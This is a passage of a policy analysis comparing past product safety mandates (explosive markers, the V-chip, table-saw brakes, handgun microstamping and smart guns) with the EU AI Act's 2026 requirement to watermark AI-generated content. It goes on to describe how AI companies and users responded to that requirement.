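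The requirement to add a marker to plastic explosives looks enforceable, since few factories make them and governments already license them closely. There is much less evidence that the marker has prevented attacks. There is no public count of the bombs that screeners have found because of it. Attacks on aircraft with plastic explosives were already rare, and airports improved their screening in many other ways over the same years, so a fall in attacks would be weak evidence that the marker worked.

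Some terrorists have also used explosives that the treaty doesn't cover. The London bombers of 2005 and the plotters who planned to blow up transatlantic airliners in 2006 made theirs from hydrogen peroxide, so even a marker in every factory-made plastic explosive could not have exposed them. The marker may not have influenced their choice, because peroxide is much easier to buy than military explosive.

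### The V-chip that few parents used

The V-chip is a circuit that lets parents block television programmes according to their ratings. Networks had little reason to help parents, because a network that labelled its shows as violent might lose viewers and advertisers to a rival that gave similar shows milder labels. The chip was also an extra cost for television makers, and few shoppers had asked for it.

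The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made the V-chip compulsory, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, set the dates. Half of new television models with screens of 13 inches or more needed one by July 1999, and all of them by January 2000. Manufacturers complied, and the television industry drew up a rating system under pressure from the same law.

Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, surveyed parents in 2001 and found that 40 per cent had a television with a V-chip. More than half of those parents didn't know they had it, and only 7 per cent of all parents had used one. In a second Kaiser survey in 2004, 15 per cent of parents had used one. In a 2007 report on television violence, the FCC described research in which only 27 per cent of mothers could work out how to program the chip.

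The ratings were unreliable too. A 1998 Kaiser content analysis found that about four in five shows containing violence lacked the label for it. The law had made every television able to read a rating, but each network still rated its own programmes, so much of the original conflict of interest remained.

The V-chip had some value despite its low use. In the 2004 survey, 61 per cent of the parents who had used it called it very useful, and many others may have preferred to supervise their children in person. As protection for most children, though, it failed on the fourth premise. Unlike the two-point automatic belt, which worked until someone disconnected it, the V-chip did nothing until a parent found the right menu and set it up.

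### Table saws that stop on touching skin

Around 2000, Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer and woodworker, invented a table saw that stops when its blade touches skin. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake, which stops the blade within milliseconds. The user usually gets only a small cut.

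Gass offered the device, SawStop, to the large toolmakers, but none of them sold a saw with it. They objected to the royalties and the added cost, and some doubted that the device was reliable. They may also have feared lawsuits, because once one company sold a saw that prevented serious finger injuries, injured people could argue that every other saw was defective. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had made this argument after he was injured on a saw without the device. SawStop later accused the toolmakers of agreeing to keep the device off their saws. A federal appeals court let part of the claim proceed in 2015, without deciding whether it was true. If it was, the firms were cooperating to avoid a safety feature rather than waiting for one another to adopt it.

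In 2003, Gass and colleagues, who owned the patents, asked the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to make this kind of protection compulsory. SawStop began selling its own saws the next year.

Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard has required a better blade guard on table saws, but it has made little difference. Emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in 2021, almost exactly as many as in 2010. Many users take the guard off, sometimes because a particular cut requires it. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) therefore proposed a performance test. A probe representing a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres, a depth that usually heals without surgery.

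| What the CPSC expected in 2023 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Injuries prevented or made less severe | 49,176 a year |
| Net benefit to society | $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year |
| Price rise for portable bench saws | up to $285 to $700 each |
| Price rise for larger saws | up to $450 to $1,000 each |

The net benefit comes to between $26,000 and $47,000 for each injury prevented or reduced. This depends on the assumption that the technology would remove 90 per cent of the cost of blade injuries. The CPSC called this conservative, because SawStop had reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. But the price of the cheapest saws would rise from $129 to $400 or more. Some woodworkers also objected that they could judge the risk for themselves. Others predicted offsetting behaviour, in which users become careless around a blade they think is harmless. The CPSC accepted that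 some might, but expected the thought of an amputation to keep most people cautious.

The most damaging objection concerned patents. Suppose that buyers will pay $100 extra for the device and that it costs $70 to build. Without a mandate, the patent owner can charge a royalty of at most $30, because toolmakers will leave the device out if the royalty is any higher. A mandate treats all toolmakers equally, but it also makes them all depend on one supplier. A toolmaker that leaves the device out must leave the market, so the patent owner can demand much of the profit on the whole saw.

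A performance test should help, since it leaves firms free to invent other ways of passing. Bosch invented one, and in CPSC tests its saw cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into the probe, about as little as SawStop's. But in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents.

By 2023 the CPSC thought the problem was fading. Two of the patents had expired, and the manufacturer Felder had a system that pulls the blade down before a hand reaches it. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* adds that SawStop offered in February 2024 to share a remaining key patent if the rule was adopted. These facts weaken the objection but don't remove it. Felder sold its system as an option on its most expensive sliding saw, while cheap bench saws make up 79 per cent of the market. One company's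 offer is also a weak basis for a permanent rule, unless the company commits to the terms before the rule takes effect.

The politics then changed, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, called for the proposal to be withdrawn, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The consumer group in the headline replied that blade injuries include 4,000 amputations and cost society more than $4 billion a year. The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), so any new attempt would need a new proposal. The CPSC now says that it prevented a monopoly, because the rule would have required a single patented technology. This is hard to reconcile with its statement two years earlier that several competing technologies appeared to exist.

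### Two handgun laws that kept new designs off the market

Microstamping is a way to link a spent cartridge to the gun that fired it. Tiny characters on a part such as the firing pin press the gun's make, model and serial number into the cartridge case. The police and the public benefit, while the buyer pays for the feature and may not want a traceable gun.

California passed a law in 2007 that required microstamping on new models of semi-automatic pistol. Legislators had foreseen the patent objection, so the requirement would begin only when the state certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer without patent restrictions. Opponents could therefore delay the requirement by keeping a patent in force, and in 2012 the *New York Times* reported that a gun-rights group had paid a fee to stop one of the patents from lapsing. The state issued its certificate in May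 2013.

No manufacturer then brought out a compliant pistol. Companies argued that the technology was unreliable and that a criminal could file down the characters or replace the part. Smith & Wesson and Ruger said they would let models drop off California's list of approved handguns rather than add the feature. They could hold out because the law exempted models already on the list. Californians could go on buying older pistols, and the companies could sell their newer ones in other states.

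The mandate therefore applied only to companies that wanted to introduce new designs. It produced no microstamped guns and kept a decade of new designs out of California, including any that were safer in other ways. In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the requirement, and the state did not ask to keep it in force during its appeal. Under a law passed later that year, dealers may sell only microstamping pistols from 2028 if the state finds the technology workable, with no general exemption for older models.

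New Jersey timed its smart-gun mandate badly. Only an authorised person can fire a smart gun, for example by using a fingerprint or wearing a watch that sends a radio signal. Gun companies already had reason to be wary of smart guns. In 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to develop them and to accept other safety measures. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales fell sharply, and its British owner sold it the next year for a small fraction of what it had paid. The boycott is stronger evidence for the rivalry premise than any survey, although customers were punishing the company for the whole agreement and not just the smart guns.

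In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that could eventually limit its dealers to selling only smart guns. Once any company had delivered a production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States, the state's attorney general could declare smart guns available. Three years after that declaration, New Jersey dealers would be barred from selling any other kind of handgun. The law waited for a production model to avoid requiring a technology that didn't yet exist.

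But the trigger meant that the first sale of a smart gun would end sales of ordinary handguns in New Jersey. People who did not object to smart guns as an option now had a reason to stop anyone from selling one. In 2014 a dealer in Maryland announced that he would stock the Armatix iP1, which fires only near a matching watch. He received death threats and backed out within a day or so. New Jersey's attorney general later decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition of a smart gun, because anybody could fire it while the watch was close by.

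Weak demand and doubts about reliability would have held smart guns back anyway, but the trigger made things worse by putting a burden on the first seller that no later seller would face. Under an ordinary mandate with a fixed date, a firm that moves early faces no extra punishment. New Jersey dropped the trigger in 2019. Its new law requires each gun shop to offer at least one smart gun, once a state commission has approved a model, and lets the shop sell ordinary guns as well. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office had suggested a similar rule for table saws, which would have let a manufacturer keep its cheap models if it also sold one with the finger-saving device. Requiring firms to offer a feature is much weaker than requiring them to include it, but it gives nobody a reason to sabotage the first product.

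### What separated success from failure

In all five cases, firms were slow to adopt the feature on their own, so their reluctance is a poor guide to whether a mandate will work. Results differed once the law was applied, depending on the products already in use, the suppliers of the technology and the people who were supposed to benefit.

For a safety mandate to take full effect, old products must wear out or be withdrawn. Cars wear out, so a rule for new cars eventually covers nearly every car on the road. Plastic explosives last much longer, so the Montreal convention had to set deadlines for old stocks. Later rules similarly set retirement dates for single-hulled oil tankers. California let existing pistol models stay on sale indefinitely, and manufacturers kept selling them under that exemption.

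Firms also need an affordable way to comply that no competitor controls. Any carmaker could fit a seat belt, but a toolmaker in 2017 might have had to buy a licence from SawStop or leave the market. But a rule can also be so flexible that firms can satisfy it with something useless, such as the three-point automatic belts that owners unbuckled almost at once. The emergency-braking pledge had a similar weakness.

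Features that work by themselves had a clear advantage. An airbag inflates and the marker in an explosive evaporates without the user doing anything. Seat belts and V-chips depended on people who mostly ignored them. Belt use rose because a second set of laws required it, but no law made parents use the V-chip. Forcing people to buckle up through the car itself had limits, since the public would not put up with the interlock.

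A watermark in AI-written text resembles both the explosive marker and the V-chip in some ways. The company adds it without any effort from the user, but someone still has to check for it. The law requires airports to screen baggage, but teachers and editors have no duty to check text for watermarks and may never do so.

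## What the EU marking rule requires

Under Article 50(2), the provider of an AI system that makes or alters images, audio, video or text must give the output a machine-readable mark, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The provider's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". How much the provider has to do also depends on the type of content, the cost of marking it and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

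The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these words. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Marking and detection

According to the guidelines, a firm does not comply if it marks its output but gives nobody the means to detect the mark. AI companies can therefore no longer mark their text but keep the detector private to avoid losing customers.

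Readers still have to check the content themselves, using a detector. The Act says that people must receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. The Commission takes this to mean the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the detector, though the wording might suggest a visible warning. Visible labels are a separate duty for deployers who publish deepfakes or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest.

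The marking rule also covers content that mixes human and machine work, and it applies whoever the user is. A chatbot's provider has to mark its output even when the user is a student doing homework, who doesn't have to label the result.

A provider may rely on a mark that its model supplier adds. The travel company in the earlier example could use OpenAI's watermark, but it would still be responsible if the watermark proved inadequate. The Commission encourages model suppliers to build in marks for their customers, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

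### Four qualities, as far as feasible

The Act's four adjectives have distinct meanings in the guidelines:

- **Effective:** the detector finds the firm's marks, and people can use it to tell the firm's AI content from other content.
- **Reliable:** the detector is accurate on unaltered content of every kind that the system produces.
- **Robust:** it stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
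- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' products, whatever marking technique each one uses.

None of these has a set passing threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the transparency code, asks firms to demonstrate "low error rates" without setting a maximum. It does list changes to test against, such as screenshots, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and translating a text into another language and back. This partly answers the complaint by Nemecek and colleagues that laws require robust watermarks without specifying how much editing they must survive, because firms now know which edits to test, though not how often the mark must survive them.

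The European Commission treats "technically feasible" as an objective standard that doesn't depend on a particular firm's resources, so a start-up can't claim that a method is infeasible because it lacks engineers. Cost is considered separately, and a provider can do less where further marking would be expensive and would barely help people recognise AI content. For example, metadata alone is enough for a car's navigation system if the output can't leave the product.

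The "state of the art" means methods that the field accepts as good practice, which excludes experimental research. Providers must improve their marks as accepted practice improves, so the duty can become stricter without a new law. But accepted practice depends partly on what the firms do. If no company deploys a stronger watermark, the standard may stay low. A company that deploys one may raise the standard for itself as well as its rivals.

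### Dates and fines

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Less than a month earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to adapt without disrupting the market. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. Nobody has to go back and mark output generated before that date.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is whichever is lower. The new regulation extended this lower ceiling to small mid-caps, which are firms that have recently outgrown the medium-sized category. Three invented firms show the difference:

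| Firm | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Large firm | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Technology giant | €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

Authorities must consider the gravity of the violation and the firm's cooperation, so actual fines may be much lower. Even the maximum might not deter the start-up. If it had a one-in-ten chance of the full €300,000 fine, its expected fine would be €30,000. At the profit of €20 per user in the earlier example, 1,500 extra users for a year would cover that. But the start-up would also risk bad publicity and an order to add the mark.

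### What the rule leaves out

Article 50(2) exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's input, and certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Commission's guidelines describe these exceptions and add several exclusions.

The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The marking rule therefore took effect while its official interpretation was still a draft. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered translations into most of the EU's official languages. The July text treats different outputs as described below,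 but a firm that relies on one of its exclusions should check the adopted wording.

| Output | What the July text requires |
|---|---|
| Source code, including comments in it | No mark |
| Single words, image captions, labels on buttons | No mark |
| Messages between machines that no person sees | No mark |
| Corrected spelling and grammar, minor stylistic polishing | No mark |
| Translations of text, transcripts of conversations | No mark |
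| Internal technical output in industry and business | No mark, under strict conditions |
| Live content in games or virtual reality that nobody records | Possibly no mark, if marking isn't feasible and users know that AI made it |
| Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Mark |

The exclusion for internal output applies only if the material is strictly technical, its use is restricted to a limited group of professionals, and the firm has safeguards to stop it from leaving the company. The exclusion could cover maintenance instructions for a factory machine but not an advertisement.

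Most of the exclusions follow from the rule's purpose of preventing deception. Code run by a computer doesn't deceive anyone about who wrote it, and watermarks work poorly in code anyway. The exclusion for translations is riskier, because a student could ask a chatbot for an essay in Spanish and put it through a separate translation tool. The tool apparently wouldn't have to mark the English version, and OpenAI has acknowledged that translation can defeat its text watermark.

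### What the transparency code asks for

Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, which the Commission published in June 2026. On 8 July the Commission concluded that the code adequately covers the Act's marking and labelling duties, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão.

Firms that sign the code must normally use two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. This applies to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Knott and colleagues had proposed a searchable log of a firm's output as an alternative to watermarking. Signatories may also keep such a log, but the code doesn't accept it as sufficient by itself.

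Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. In the simplified scheme from the first section, a marked passage of 200 tokens would contain 120 favoured ones, against 100 expected by chance, and

*z* = (120 − 100) / (√200/2) ≈ 2.8.

Unmarked text would score at least this high by luck about three times in 1,000. That is rare enough to justify a closer look, but a school that checked thousands of short answers would wrongly suspect several honest students. According to the code, the threshold is expected to fall as methods improve.

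Signatories must provide a detector free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge groups such as journalists, researchers and educational institutions. If the public may see the content, the public must normally have access to the detector. But a firm may limit the detector for text in a chat window to verified experts with a legitimate need, because watermarks in that text are less reliable. Schools are eligible, but a reader who is only curious about an article may have no way to check it.

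By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can run a shared detector, accept queries through a common interface, or put a public signpost in the content that shows which company's detector to use. At present, a teacher might have to try each company's detector, and every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. A reliable signpost would remove the need for most of those tests.

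### What signing changes

Signing the code adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the Commission. Signing also doesn't prove compliance. The EU's amending regulation notes that such codes don't create a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage a firm gets from following an official harmonised standard.

A signatory gets a more predictable inspection. Authorities will focus on whether it has followed the code, and they may reduce a fine in light of its efforts. A firm that opts out of part of the code loses this advantage for that part.

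About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission suggests that firms that don't sign compare their own methods with the code's measures and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. On its page about the code, the Commission adds that different national authorities will assess these firms individually. Authorities may therefore use the code as the benchmark even for firms that reject it.

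### Three meanings of "uniform"

The EU marking rule imposes the same duty on everyone it covers, but it does not require them all to use the same technique or start on the same date.

Every provider that supplies a generative system to the EU market must mark the system's output, wherever the provider is based, whether or not it charges, and even if the system is open-source. The argument for a mandate depends most on this uniformity, because the same duty should apply when someone switches from one general-purpose chatbot to another. The exclusions mostly preserve it, since they depend on what a product does and not on who sells it, so two competing translation tools are both exempt.

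Companies could still compete by stretching the exclusions. A writing assistant must mark text it rewrites but not a user's draft that it only polishes, so a company whose customers dislike watermarks has a reason to describe as much of its product as possible as polishing. Small firms have the same duty as large ones, but their maximum fine is lower, so they have less to lose by ignoring it.

The code doesn't require any single technical solution, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*. Signatories may replace the code's layers with another method if they can show that it works at least as well. This flexibility avoids the problem that arose with table saws, where one patent owner might have controlled the only practical way to comply.

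But it also allows firms to compete by weakening their marks. Suppose company A's watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50 to 60 per cent, while B's raises it only to 52 per cent. In an essay of 1,000 words, A's mark gives a *z* of about 6.3 and B's gives about 1.3, which could easily be chance. Both companies mark their text, but a student who wants to avoid detection should choose B. If enough students learn this, A loses customers to B just as it would if B had no watermark.

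The code should make such a weak mark hard to defend, because B would have to document its error rates and authorities could review them. But B may design its own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Limiting the text detector to experts might also slow the shift to weak marks, since students would find it harder to learn which chatbot is safest for cheating.

The start dates differed too. A chatbot launched in September 2026 had to mark its text at once, while an established competitor could wait until December. For those months the rule put new companies at the disadvantage that a mandate is supposed to remove, and it rewarded companies that launched in July. The effect on sales was probably small, since few people would choose a chatbot because its text would go unmarked for a few more weeks. The EU's exemption for older AI systems ended after four months, unlike California's exemption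 for older pistols.

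## What AI firms did before and after the marking rule

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly promised the White House, among other things, to develop watermarks or provenance metadata for AI-generated audio and images, along with tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. Eight more companies, including Adobe and Stability AI, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

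The White House pledge set no deadline for the marks and carried no penalty. It covered only systems released after a company had developed its marking method, so a company that was slow to develop one didn't break the pledge. It also left out text, so OpenAI could hold back its text watermark and still comply. The pledge is therefore a poor guide to whether a joint pledge on text would have worked.

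The companies made some progress on images. OpenAI began adding signed metadata to its pictures in 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, called that metadata trivial to remove. It noted that Meta put invisible marks on images, and it found no watermarking at two other companies.

### Fifty image generators in 2025

The best baseline is the audit that Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out at Maastricht University, more than a year before the marking rule applied. They chose 50 image generators:

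- Ten came from companies that had trained their own image model and let people in Europe try it free, such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney.
- Thirty came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store.
- Ten were popular open models and small apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The researchers prompted each generator for two images, one of a PhD student and one a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If it refused to draw Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the company's documentation, any public code and the image files for signs of a mark. They checked the files with a metadata reader, the checking tool for C2PA metadata, and detectors for the two kinds of invisible watermark they had found in use.

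A machine-readable mark was found in 19 of the 50 systems (38 per cent). Four systems (8 per cent) automatically put a visible label on deepfakes. Another five added one only in the free version or when the user chose it.

| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark on at least some images | Visible label, automatic or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model, disclosed | 15 | 6 | 3 |
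| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Own brand, underlying model not disclosed | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Most companies with their own model marked their images before any EU law required it. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that they had their own reasons, since many also run a search engine or a social network and may want to keep AI-generated images out of their feeds and training data. Fear of losing customers therefore did not stop most of the big companies from adding invisible marks to images.

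The 38 per cent figure is generous because, of the 19 systems it includes, five marked only some of their images and 11 used metadata without a watermark. Only Google's Gemini combined the two, which is roughly what the transparency code now calls for. But the researchers may have missed watermarks that no public detector can read. They also counted every system once, so ChatGPT had the same weight as a little-known phone app. The share of all AI images that carried a mark could therefore have been much higher than 38 per cent.

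Six of the eight systems with watermarks apparently got them from an open-source library that popular image models use. The companies behind those six did not mention the watermark, and some may not have known about it. Many other apps built on the same models had no detectable watermark, so the model developer's marking did not reliably reach the finished product.

Visible labels fit the rivalry premise better. Five of the nine systems with labels let users remove them by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. A company can charge for removing a label only if some customers dislike the label enough to pay. Rijsbosch and colleagues also think large companies avoided visible labels because of their effect on users, since the labels are neither expensive nor difficult to add.

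### Text marks since August 2026

Text watermarking lagged behind image watermarking. Google had watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, but OpenAI had still not released its text watermark and Anthropic had not yet introduced one.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in its help pages that every Claude model launched from 2 August would watermark its text, and that users couldn't turn the watermark off. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, took the quiet announcement as a sign that the watermark was for compliance rather than a new feature. Anthropic has since added marks to older models. In November, it listed 18 models, 14 of which supported text watermarks both in its own products and through cloud companies such as Amazon. The other four, all older, had only partial support.

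OpenAI took longer. In August it told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its marks to text but did not explain how or when, Information Age reported. On 5 October it announced its watermark, textGrain, which was due to reach ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

Microsoft's office software uses several marks together. Microsoft (2026) explains that Copilot's text carries a watermark from the underlying AI model, and that files Copilot creates can carry signed metadata. Editing a document can break that metadata, so Office also stores a simpler marker inside the file that survives editing. This marker shows only that someone used an AI-enabled version of Office, and Microsoft warns that AI may not have written any particular passage.

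Mistral, a French AI company, released its marks on 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in its chatbot, Vibe, including for other companies' models that Vibe hosts. It is off by default for businesses that build on Mistral's models because, Mistral says, they may want to use a different marking method in their own products.

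| Company | Text marking by early December 2026 | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | On in the Gemini app and website | No public text detector |
| Anthropic | On for supported models | Eligible organisations |
| OpenAI | EU rollout in ChatGPT and Codex, optional for businesses that build on its models | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Microsoft | On in Microsoft 365 Copilot, through the underlying model | Depends on the model's supplier |
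| Mistral | On in Vibe, optional for businesses that build on its models | Anyone, through a web page |

The details of Google's and OpenAI's detectors come from *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* (2026), a guide by the proofreading company Vappingo. Meta's position on marking text is less clear. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Meta attached C2PA metadata to synthetic media, but a chatbot's text needs a different kind of mark.

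Nearly everything in the table comes from companies' descriptions of their own products. The Maastricht researchers generated images and tested the files themselves. An outsider could now run a similar test on Mistral's text, because the detector is public, but would need permission to test Claude or ChatGPT.

### Who has signed the transparency code

The European Commission keeps a public list of companies and organisations that have signed the transparency code. The list grew from about 190 signatories at the end of July to 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The provider count isn't limited to companies with a legal duty to mark, because firms that sell detectors or supply models to others may also sign that section.

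Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on the European code's provider list. xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not, although Amazon, Apple, Adobe and Stability AI had joined the voluntary White House pledge.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a company doesn't mark its output. Of the ten companies in the Maastricht audit that had their own image model, only Google and OpenAI had signed by 18 November. Yet six of the other eight had already marked their images in 2025, including xAI, Midjourney, Adobe and Stability AI. Some companies may prefer to defend their own method. The list of signatories alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek and Alibaba mark their output.

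Signing the code is also weak evidence that a company has marks in place. OpenAI announced its support for the code on 11 June, nearly four months before it said how it would mark text. Mistral had signed too, but introduced its marks only when the transition period ended.

### How users reacted to Claude's watermark

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the complaints into four claims: that the watermark makes Claude's writing worse, especially its code; that it secretly identifies users; that anyone can easily remove it; and that nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other, and research on similar watermarks supports neither. Light editing tends to leave these watermarks in place, but thorough rewording removes them.

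To test the complaint about quality, Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of Google's watermark, on which Anthropic based its own, on two open-weight models. In prose, the watermark made no more difference than rerunning the same model with a different random seed. In code, it lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing. But Anthropic's settings may differ from those in the experiment, and it has not published matched answers with and without the watermark.

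The privacy complaint is harder to settle. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user, and the published method works that way. But a company could give each customer a different secret key, then trace a text to a customer by finding the key that fits. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an independent audit could rule it out.

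Other critics objected that Anthropic marks too much. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complained that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replied that only the words Claude chooses can carry the watermark, so a few corrected commas would probably leave too little to detect. But the watermark does apply to translations and can appear in code comments, both of which the Commission's July guidelines excluded. Marking everything is probably simpler for Anthropic than working out which answers are exempt.

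Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, a tool that supposedly removes the watermark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. A star is a free bookmark, so the count reflects curiosity as well as any serious wish to hide the use of AI.

In OpenAI's 2023 survey, nearly 30 per cent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Claude users were in a similar position for about two months after Anthropic's announcement, when new Claude models watermarked their text and ChatGPT did not. Some users reportedly cancelled, but the reports don't give the proportion who left or where they went.

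A better test would compare cancellations at both companies over the same weeks. Suppose the monthly cancellation rate rose from 5 to 7 per cent for Claude and from 5 to 6 per cent for ChatGPT. The watermark might then explain the loss of about 1 per cent of Claude's subscribers. A new model or a price change at either company would make that estimate unreliable, and it would exclude people who kept their subscriptions but used Claude less.

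Anthropic's assurance that other major developers would add watermarks also gave its customers a reason not to switch. If customers believed it, Anthropic may have lost fewer of them than the survey suggests, even before its rivals added watermarks.

### How much of the change the law caused

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented their text watermarks as a response to the AI Act. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) described OpenAI's move the same way, and *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) called the companies' moves a "regulatory-driven turn". This explanation is plausible, but a company with angry customers has a reason to blame a law for an unpopular feature.

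OpenAI's decision to watermark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's stated motives. Better technology or a general change in attitude would not explain why OpenAI limited the default to the EU. Anthropic, by contrast, applied its watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region.

The default settings support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Mistral both leave text marking off by default for businesses that build on their models. Mistral says these customers may prefer another method, which could also explain the default. But both companies turn marking on automatically in their own EU chatbots, for which they themselves are legally responsible.

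A rival explanation is that text watermarks had become easier to add. Google published its method in 2024 and released the code, and Anthropic uses a version of it. This probably made compliance easier, but Anthropic could have adopted the method much earlier and did so only in the month the rule took effect.

The law's effect on image marking is harder to judge. Most of the large companies in the Maastricht audit already marked their images in 2025, and OpenAI added watermarks to its images and audio before the rule applied. This trend might have continued without the AI Act, in which case comparing the months before and after August 2026 would overstate the law's effect. But the EU adopted the Act in 2024 with the starting date already set, so some companies may have acted early because they knew the duty was coming. The same comparison would then understate the effect.

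Laws in China and California could explain some of the progress on images. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, including hidden ones in file metadata, and California passed a law in 2024 on hidden marks in images, audio and video. Mistral said its marks were meant to satisfy rules around the world, including the EU's. Neither the Chinese nor the Californian law would explain why OpenAI limited its default text watermark to Europe.

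The transparency code also makes it harder to tell what effect the legal duty had. Companies signed the code together shortly before the duty began, so each could see that its main rivals had made the same commitment. In an assurance game, that might have been enough to make them comply without any threat of a fine. Companies also helped to draft the code. OpenAI says that it contributed, along with hundreds of others. Some of the measures may therefore describe what large companies were already able or planning to do.

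The evidence from 2026 also comes mainly from large companies, while most of the unmarked systems in the 2025 audit came from smaller ones. If all ten systems with their own model now marked their images and the other 40 had not changed, the overall figure would rise only from 38 to 42 per cent. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool, so other researchers can repeat the test on the small apps.

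## Open-source exemptions and models anyone can download

Many of the small image apps in the Maastricht audit ran on models that anyone can download. Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share them. But the exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems or systems that fall under Article 50, which contains the marking rule. William Fry, an Irish law firm, confirms that open-source systems remain fully subject to that article. A volunteer who puts a free image generator online must therefore meet the same marking requirement as Google.

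Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) has little practical effect. Most of the Act's duties concern systems that the exemption does not cover.

### Where the duty stops

The marking rule still leaves a gap because it applies to systems, not models. A developer that releases only a model's weights, the numbers set during training, may therefore not have to comply, however many people download them.

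A developer isn't the provider of the products other firms build with its model, whether the model is open-source or private and rented out. But a private model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can mark all of its output, while a developer that publishes its weights gives up that control.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from some of the duties that apply to developers of general-purpose models. According to a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, they need not prepare technical documentation or an information pack for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what went into it, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains. Under the conditions listed in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations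 for general-purpose AI models*, the developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and must not make money from it. Models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, don't qualify.

None of these duties involves marking output. A developer that starts charging for its model loses the exemption and has to do the paperwork, but still doesn't have to add a watermark. But the exemption could make marking harder for companies that build on an open model, because the model's developer doesn't have to prepare information for them. They depend on whatever the developer chooses to publish about watermarks.

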